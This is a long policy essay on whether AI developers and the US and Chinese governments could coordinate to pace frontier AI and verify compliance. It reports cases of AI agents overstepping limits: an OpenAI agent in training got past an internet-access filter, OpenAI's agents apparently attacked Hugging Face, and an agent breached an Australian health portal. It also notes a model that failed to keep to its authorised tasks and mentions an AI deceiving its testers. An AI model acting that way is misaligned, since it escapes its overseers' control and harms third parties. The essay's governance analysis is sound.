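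Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the worry about a commercial race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, is currently winning it. A leader's self-interest does not make a proposal bad, since any workable agreement has to suit the leader too. The difficulty is getting the other companies to agree. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, but a company in fourth place may take this to mean that it would have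 to stay there.

### What the companies did next

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had stopped that training run and announced that it was pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Press Trust of India reported the incident and OpenAI's response. Three days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

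Those who made these decisions gave something up, and nobody else had promised anything in return. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI did not know what standards its rivals were applying. They do not give the date training resumed.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, but the companies are to meet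 regularly to work out standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. The regular meetings may be the useful part, since they give six competitors a place to discuss a stricter rule.

By mid-October, six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space and internal access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see the models' architecture or customers' data. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but thinks neither has delivered the full access it promised.

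In its 5 November report, as summarised by Tech Trenches, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Any speed limit would need a measurement of this kind, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a rival would have to trust METR's estimate. The report also suggests that the summer's pauses did not slow progress much overall.

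On 30 November each of the two companies proposed a rule for the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable but wants a legal limit on the pace of development. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also moved the main training run for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The lead has changed hands so often that a company can easily lose it in six weeks.

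A waiting period adds to the generation time in Ord's sense. Suppose a developer now needs four months per generation. A 14-day wait lengthens that by at most 12%, and by less if researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. A 60-day wait could add 50%. The rule would slow developers much more during a take-off, when each generation might otherwise take only weeks. A 60-day wait would allow no more than six generations a year, and a 14-day wait no more than 26. A developer could still get around the rule by improving one model in many small steps, none of which counted as a new frontier model.

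OpenAI's rule would limit the level of capability, not the speed of the loop. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold in a series. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI suggests perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity reflects how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure even though competitors can learn from it. The measure's weakness is that two models may predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they can do with tools. OpenAI also didn't give figures for the thresholds or name a body to enforce them.

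A capability threshold stops whoever reaches it first, while a waiting period is hardest on the developer that relies most on its newest model for research. The companies would therefore probably have to bargain over which rule to adopt as well as how strict to make it.

| Restraint in 2026 | Duration | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Unilateral |
| OpenAI and Anthropic each suspend some training | A few weeks in the summer | Parallel |
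| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | From September, no end date given | Unilateral |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From September | Unilateral |
| Anthropic takes in evaluators and OpenAI promises to match it | From September | Close to coordination, but about access |
| Six companies sign the Accord | From 29 September | Joint, but with no limit on pace |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | November to January or later | Unilateral |
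| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | From November | Unilateral |

OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators is the only case here in which one developer clearly acted because another had, but Anthropic's commitment did not depend on OpenAI's. By the start of December, no frontier developer had publicly agreed with another to limit its pace of development.

### What competition law allows

One reason may be that such an agreement could be illegal. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Violations can be crimes, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

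Concern for safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress. Courts are more lenient towards shared technical standards, where they usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement on how to test models would therefore be fairly safe legally, while an agreement not to train larger models for six months would be risky, though no court has yet ruled on anything like the latter.

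Under antitrust law, a company may pause alone or copy a rival's pause, provided there is no agreement between them. The race models, however, require a bargain in which each side stops because the other does, and that could violate the law. Even an open offer to a rival can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its competitor to raise prices.

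There are several ways round the obstacle:

- Congress could impose the limit itself, as Amodei proposes. Companies that obey a law need no agreement, and competition law generally leaves them free to ask for one together.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives those who take part a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for medical supplies. An administration would have to treat slower AI development as a matter of national defence, a term that in this act includes the protection of critical infrastructure.
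- The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue over a plan. This does not bind private plaintiffs.
- European law exempts an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, if its restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition.

All but the last need an American government willing to help, and according to Romero, Trump rejected the slowdown. The president's signature on the Accord also does not suspend the Sherman Act. Still, antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than the others, because a government that wanted a pause could remove it with tools it already has. Having lawyers clear a draft agreement in advance would save months.

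### Investors and customers

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that Tech Trenches puts at $81 billion. The prospectus mentioned a training delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original date. But it also concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so there probably was some delay. Securities law may therefore help coordination modestly, by making it riskier to lie about a pause.

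Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches infers that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company money, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of that. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profit. That protects them in court if they choose caution, but customers can still leave for a better model.

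Both companies also kept selling their products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before the share offering. The companies mostly delayed future training and the riskiest releases. They could afford those delays, and it is hard to tell from outside how much more either would give up if a pause threatened its main products.

### Developers who stay outside

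Google signed the Accord, and Hassabis backed pacing. Yet Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Romero thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled away from everyone else. If so, a pact between the two might be enough for a while. But Google claims that its latest model leads one index of coding agents, which suggests that they haven't pulled away from Google.

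Whether an outsider can undo a pause depends on how long the pause is compared with the outsider's lag. Suppose the members of a pact slow to half speed while an outsider six months behind continues at full speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the outsider catches up after 12 months. The members make six months of progress in that time, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If they slow to three-quarters speed instead, the outsider catches up after 24 months and the members make 18 months of progress, so they still gain six months. However the members spread the slowdown, the extra time they get before losing their lead equals the outsider's lag.

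Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pact among American companies could therefore gain 6 to 12 months before a Chinese developer caught up, which is at best the low end of the year or two he hopes for. If an American rival stayed outside the pact, it would gain only a few months, and open-weight models would limit it to about the same. Any of these lags is long enough for a six-week delay to secure a model's weights, but a year of alignment research would use up even the longest.

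The lag can change, however. An outsider that trains its models on the answers of the leaders' models slows down when the leaders do. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and measures against this kind of copying. Both would lengthen the lag and so increase the time a pact could gain, but they would also give the Chinese government more reason to see pacing as a way to keep China behind.

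## Could the United States and China reach an agreement in time?

A pact among American developers can gain them only as much time as Chinese developers need to catch up. Gaining more time requires the Chinese government's agreement. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments started talking about AI again and agreed on some first steps, but none of these limits how fast anyone develops AI. To help in an intelligence explosion, the talks would have to produce such a limit within a few months to about two years.

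### What each government wants and fears

The American government's first aim is to keep its lead. "We must stay ahead," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026). Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called frontier American developers the best defence. The same day, President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's name for all AI, including today's. But Trump also fears that the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

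Chinese officials talk about AI development and governance together. In May, a foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should promote AI and improve its governance for the common welfare of the international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, President Xi Jinping called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

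The United States and China disagree about who else should have a say. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, insists that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

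Neither government has publicly proposed a joint limit on the pace of AI development, and China might well reject one. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports his view and repeats a Chinese argument that nuclear weapons negotiations with the United States and Russia would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. Chinese officials could similarly object that a limit on AI would leave their country in second place.

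An intelligence explosion could leave China much further behind. If American progress became ten times as fast, then even if China stayed only six months behind, the gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace. If an agreement held both countries to today's pace, the gap would stay at six months, and American developers would have more time to learn to control their systems. So there is probably a deal that suits both sides, provided that both governments expect an explosion and fear it. Chinese leaders who don't expect one will see the limit as an American trick to stay ahead. American leaders who expect one but don't fear it have little reason to sign.

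### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments had tried before. They agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In November 2024, a year after the agreement to hold talks, Xi and President Biden agreed on one principle, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

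Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue, and Xi visited Washington in September. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists among the results of that visit a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both names are too broad to show which systems the talks cover.

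The governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, some analysts thought the dialogue would matter more in the long run than the summit's trade results, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

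Trump still opposed slowing down at that point. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

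Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its effect depends largely on which actions count as major and what counts as involvement, since even a commander who has thirty seconds to approve an AI's plan is involved in the decision.

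On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", which KJZZ describes as a new move for him. He did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition could rule out any strict limit on the pace of AI development, because investors value AI companies largely for the progress they expect. The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

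### What an incident channel would need

A government can't warn another about an incident that its own companies have kept from it. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. Both countries now require some of this reporting. Since January 2026, a California law has given large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. Someone would still have to pass the report to the federal government and then to the Chinese government. Chinese rules make companies report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they might not cover an AI that deceives its testers without breaching any computer system.

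Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The governments would then need to decide which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met Triolo's threshold but not Kyle Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it obliges companies to reveal more of their embarrassing failures to a rival country.

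Triolo thinks each side would also need dedicated technical staff to understand the messages, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, wants news of an incident that affects nuclear command systems to reach the two leaders quickly.

The staff would often have to judge whether an apparent accident was deliberate. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, fears that governments could mistake AI cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A phone call would offer limited reassurance, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. Handing over technical evidence and helping the victim stop the agents would be more convincing. But such evidence might expose how a company's systems work, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides protect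 sensitive information well.

None of these thresholds covers an intelligence explosion itself. An AI could suddenly triple the speed of its developer's research without causing an accident or harming anyone. To cover this, the governments would have to announce certain activities in advance as well as report accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to something similar in 1988, when each promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile test launches. An AI version could require notice before a developer hands a given share of its research over to AI. The leading country would then be telling its rival that the gap was about to grow, so it would probably want something in return.

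### How far could the talks go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation hard. He still sees some value in dialogue, which could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

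*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes deliberately modest talks, in which officials would exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems rather than negotiate anything like an arms control treaty. Based on the stalled Geneva meeting, it recommends that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts.

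Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thinks that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risks the most realistic short-term goal. He and McGuire differ less about the next few months than their tones suggest. Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether small agreements lead to large ones. Trump's announcement of guardrails is a sign that they might, since he had resisted the idea two months earlier, but it is weak evidence because it gave no details. Countries also gain confidence in each other by keeping promises over years, and an intelligence explosion may not leave enough time for that.

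The sharpest dispute is about US export controls on chips. Triolo argues that denying China technology will make technical safety talks harder, and the journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Domino Theory, an online magazine, reports both views. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks.

Events in November only partly support Triolo's worry. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi gave Trump a warm welcome and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But talks require little of Xi, and he might be much less willing to accept a limit on Chinese AI while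 the United States was also restricting the hardware.

Mallaby's trade offers China something it lacks. But Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. Only better chips might tempt them, and those would speed up Chinese AI. The trade therefore makes sense only if the pact limits how the buyers use the chips.

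### Where other countries come in

Trump regards the United States and China as the only serious contenders, and if he is right, a deal between them could be enough at first. Other countries matter because they have chips or could get them. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres.

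A limit on pace would have the same weak point, because a developer restricted at home could rent hardware abroad. The two governments would need the host countries' help, or enough control over chip exports to do without it. Trump says he will not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he enforces that, inspectors will have fewer foreign sites to watch, but the countries that miss out on data centres will have less to lose by helping someone else.

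AI agents can also harm countries other than the United States and China. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. A hotline between the United States and China would not have warned Australia. Still, starting with a small group has worked before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests among themselves, and dozens of other countries soon joined.

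### How long have agreements taken?

The record of nuclear diplomacy gives an idea of the time needed:

| Agreement | Start of talks | Concluded | Time taken | Further time until in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | December 1962 | June 1963 | 6 months | 2 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | Almost 3 years | 20 months |
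| Iran nuclear deal | July 2012 | July 2015 | 3 years | 6 months |

The starting dates are debatable. Ireland had proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and European governments had negotiated with Iran since 2003, so both agreements took much longer if counted from those dates. The table also includes only successes, which leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan, which nobody ever signed.

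Of the four agreements, only the hotline was negotiated quickly enough to fit comfortably into a window of months to two years. In Chan and colleagues' timetable, AI progress reaches ten times today's pace about 17 months after the day AI takes over all of the research. If negotiations began that day and went as quickly as those over the hotline, they would finish 11 months before progress reached that pace. If they took as long as those over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would finish about a year and a half after it did, and the resulting treaty would still not be in force. The hotline was also the easiest of the four to agree on, since it required neither side to give anything up. The incident channel resembles the hotline, while a limit on pace is closer to the other three agreements.

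These averages cover whole negotiations, and the last stage can go faster. After almost five years of talks, the negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban in ten days in July 1963. They did this by leaving out underground tests, for which the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three. Distant instruments could detect the other kinds of test, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. Countries went on testing underground for decades. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise begin with the restrictions that are easiest to check, though the parts they left out might be the most dangerous.

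Another short cut would be an interim deal, as in the Iran talks. In November 2013, about twenty months before the final deal, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5% in return for some relief from sanctions. A temporary freeze on the largest AI training runs could likewise keep the situation stable while officials negotiated the rest of the agreement.

Legal requirements can also cause delay. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, whereas a president can make a political agreement like the Iran deal alone. But a successor can drop such an agreement just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018. An understanding that rests on Trump's friendship with Xi could be dropped in the same way. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen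 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

There are reasons to expect an agreement on AI to take longer than agreements on nuclear weapons did. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that more parties have to take part, because competing private companies develop American AI, and that people disagree widely about how far and how fast AI will go. But the leaders meet unusually often. In 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, had a named dialogue and a planned channel in September, and had a military principle in November, whereas the earlier talks took a year to produce one principle. Even so, Trump and Xi had only an outline after six months.

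### Would a disaster help?

Fear has sometimes made governments move fast. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States proposed the hotline less than two months after it ended. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Trump moved towards guardrails in November 2026 while under pressure over growing technology outages at home, as KJZZ notes, though the timing doesn't prove that the outages changed his mind.

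Other shocks have stopped talks. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris that was to discuss the test ban. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in times of tension, but the declined call shows that one side may not answer.

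The difference seems to be whom people blame. Chernobyl was a Soviet accident on Soviet soil, while each government saw the spy plane and the balloon as the other's doing. So an American AI that wrecked an American power grid might bring the two sides together, but if it wrecked a Chinese one, Beijing's first reaction could be to retaliate. After any disaster, governments may also conclude that AI is an even more powerful weapon than they had thought, which would give them a reason to develop it faster. Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan anyway, because during a fast take-off the first one might come too late or be too large.

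### What governments could prepare now

Countries agreed on the Chernobyl convention so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already worked out how to report such accidents, in guidelines published in January 1985, more than a year before the explosion. Officials could prepare for an AI pause in the same way by agreeing in advance on definitions, points of contact and the exact steps each country would take in the first days. They could also give themselves the legal power to order a pause.

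Scholars and retired officers can do some of this work through unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS values such talks as a way to keep communication going and build expert consensus that officials can use later. It considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes that the two sides instead look for red lines both can accept.

The most ambitious version would be a complete agreement that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contained a provision that worked this way. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and no veto could prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule, although Russia and China refused to accept that they had.

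A trigger for AI would invite the same kind of quarrel. Suppose a pause began once AI progress reached twice its earlier speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was about twofold, but its range was so wide that each government could pick a number that suited its position. The leading country would also have to decide whether to pause just when its lead was growing fastest and it had the most to gain by refusing.

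A cruder trigger would leave less to argue about. Each president could have the right to call one 30-day pause a year, for any reason, that would bind both countries. The country that was behind would have to stop its developers too, so it could not use the pause to catch up as long as the other country could verify that they had stopped.

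## Could each side check that the other was complying?

A 30-day pause is worth calling only if each government can find out within days that the other country's developers have stopped. This is hard to prove because a country can demonstrate an AI system it has, but not the absence of a secret one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the problem gets easier if the forbidden activity depends on something that exists in a known and limited quantity. The more of it inspectors can account for, the less is available for secret projects.

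### Why inspectors would count chips

In AI, the obvious thing to track is compute. Algorithms and data take up almost no space, and electricity goes to every home and factory, so tracking any of them would be hopeless or very intrusive. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips for months at a time, and only a few companies make these chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its whole scheme on accounting for compute, as does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which proposes a worldwide halt.

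Knowing where the chips are is only part of the job. Baker and colleagues divide it into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The computations that a company declared really happened as it described them.
- Those computations obeyed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large computations.
- There are no large data centres that nobody declared.

A government that wanted to cheat would lie about whatever was hardest to check, so the scheme is roughly as reliable as its weakest part. Excellent instruments in the known data centres, for example, are of little use if nobody is looking for unknown ones.

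### What each check can establish

The methods differ in how much they detect and how much they expose. Most of the readiness assessments below come from Baker and colleagues, and some come from Harack and colleagues.

| Check | What it can detect | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from their declared location | Who owns the chips and where they are | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
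| Visits to data centres | Undeclared rooms and equipment, or tampering with instruments | The layout and hardware of the site | Long practised in nuclear inspections |
| Network taps | Computing that does not match the declaration | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Simple versions perhaps within months, the strongest much later |
| Power meters and other sensors | Large amounts of unexplained computing | How hard the chips are working, and when | Simple devices, but unfinished methods of analysis |
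| Repeating parts of the declared work | False accounts of how a company trained or ran a model | Code, data and models, unless trusted computers shield them | Needs more research and secure computers |
| Security features in the chips | Which code and data the chips used | Potentially everything, unless the chips restrict it | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Available soonest |
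| National intelligence | Secret sites and false declarations | Whatever the agencies can find | Already in use |

Inspectors would account for chips by following a random sample from the factory to the scrapyard. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer, shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining compulsory reporting with supply records, electricity data, and police and intelligence work. That seems feasible if a country's government wants to find the chips, but otherwise the search depends mostly on foreign intelligence.

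Inspectors can visit a data centre while it is under construction, as nuclear inspectors do with new plants, and check that it matches its plans. A visit shows which chips are there, but not what they are computing.

To check compliance, inspectors need instruments such as network taps and power meters. A network tap records a sample of the traffic between chips or servers, which inspectors compare with what the declared work should produce. A power meter helps them estimate the total amount of computing. They can also pick random segments of a declared training run and repeat them on computers they trust. If the results roughly match, the company probably did what it said, and if the declared work also accounts for nearly all the power, the company could have done little other computing. But the estimates have error margins, so a small amount of undeclared computing could go unnoticed.

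The inspected country will worry that such a device could spy on it or disable its data centres, so both sides would have to agree on a simple design and take apart random samples of the devices. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because full coverage could require millions of devices, and a tap on every link between chips would mean redesigning the hardware around the chips. Putting one sensor on each rack of servers would be quicker but less precise. Several months looks plausible for a rough system at the largest sites, but not for a complete one.

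Security features inside the chips could provide the most exact check. A chip could sign a digital certificate listing the code and data it had used to produce a model. Some leading chips already have the basic features, but such technology has a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Designers often cannot fix a flaw in a chip after it is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

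### People as a source of evidence

Staff can report violations without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. Inspectors could meet employees regularly and in private, show them some of what their employer had declared, and ask whether it was true. They could offer rewards and anonymity and, to protect other secrets, keep to a narrow list of questions agreed in advance. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened they are.

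An intelligence explosion would weaken this check when it was most needed. If AI did nearly all the research, far fewer people would know what it was working on. Some managers and technicians would remain, but a handful of loyal staff would be much less likely to talk than a thousand researchers.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections. Smaller countries could also rely to some extent on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, which makes its evidence less convincing to others.

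### What would be ready in time?

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible and a few years might be enough. Either is too long if the effort begins only once AI has taken over the research, because in the timetable discussed earlier, research reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. Funding has been small. In 2024, one programme to develop verification hardware received 4.1 million dollars in grants, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

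In an emergency, governments would have to rely on intelligence gathering, interviews, visits to known sites and simple meters. These methods would be much better for checking compliance with a simple rule than with a complicated one. If two countries agreed to switch off the chips in certain data centres, an inspector with a power meter could confirm it within hours. A rule that let companies go on serving customers but forbade them to build better AI would be much harder to check.

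The usual version of that rule forbids *training*, in which a model learns, and permits *inference*, in which people use a finished model. Patterns of power use can help inspectors tell the two apart. But automated AI researchers are models running inference, so a ban on training would still let millions of them design the next system, even if nobody could yet train it. To stop automated research, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, or the agreement would have to limit how many chips a developer could reserve for its own use.

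Any of these checks could also raise a false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then running a focused investigation, and then temporarily shutting down the suspect chips. In a take-off, the shutdown may have to come first, because a guilty developer could make years' worth of progress during even a three-month investigation.

### When a few chips can do more

Unlike warheads, chips become more useful as algorithms improve, so a number of chips that inspectors could safely overlook this year may be dangerous later.

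Suppose that inspectors miss 1.5% of a country's chips, and that algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year. To match what the whole stock can do today, the hidden chips need to become 1/0.015, or about 67, times more efficient. That takes t years, where

3^t = 67, so t = ln 67 / ln 3 ≈ 3.8

If progress is ten times as fast, the hidden chips catch up with today's stock in under five months. The threefold yearly rate may also be too low. Chan and colleagues use a doubling every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year. At that rate, catching up takes a little over two years, or less than three months if progress is ten times as fast.

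A fixed limit on the size of training runs weakens at the same rate. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit next year will be as good as one three times the size today. After 3.8 years, it will be as good as one 67 times the size. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, they would have to make that cut about every five weeks. The agreement could include a formula to lower the limit automatically, but someone would still have to measure how fast the algorithms were improving, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

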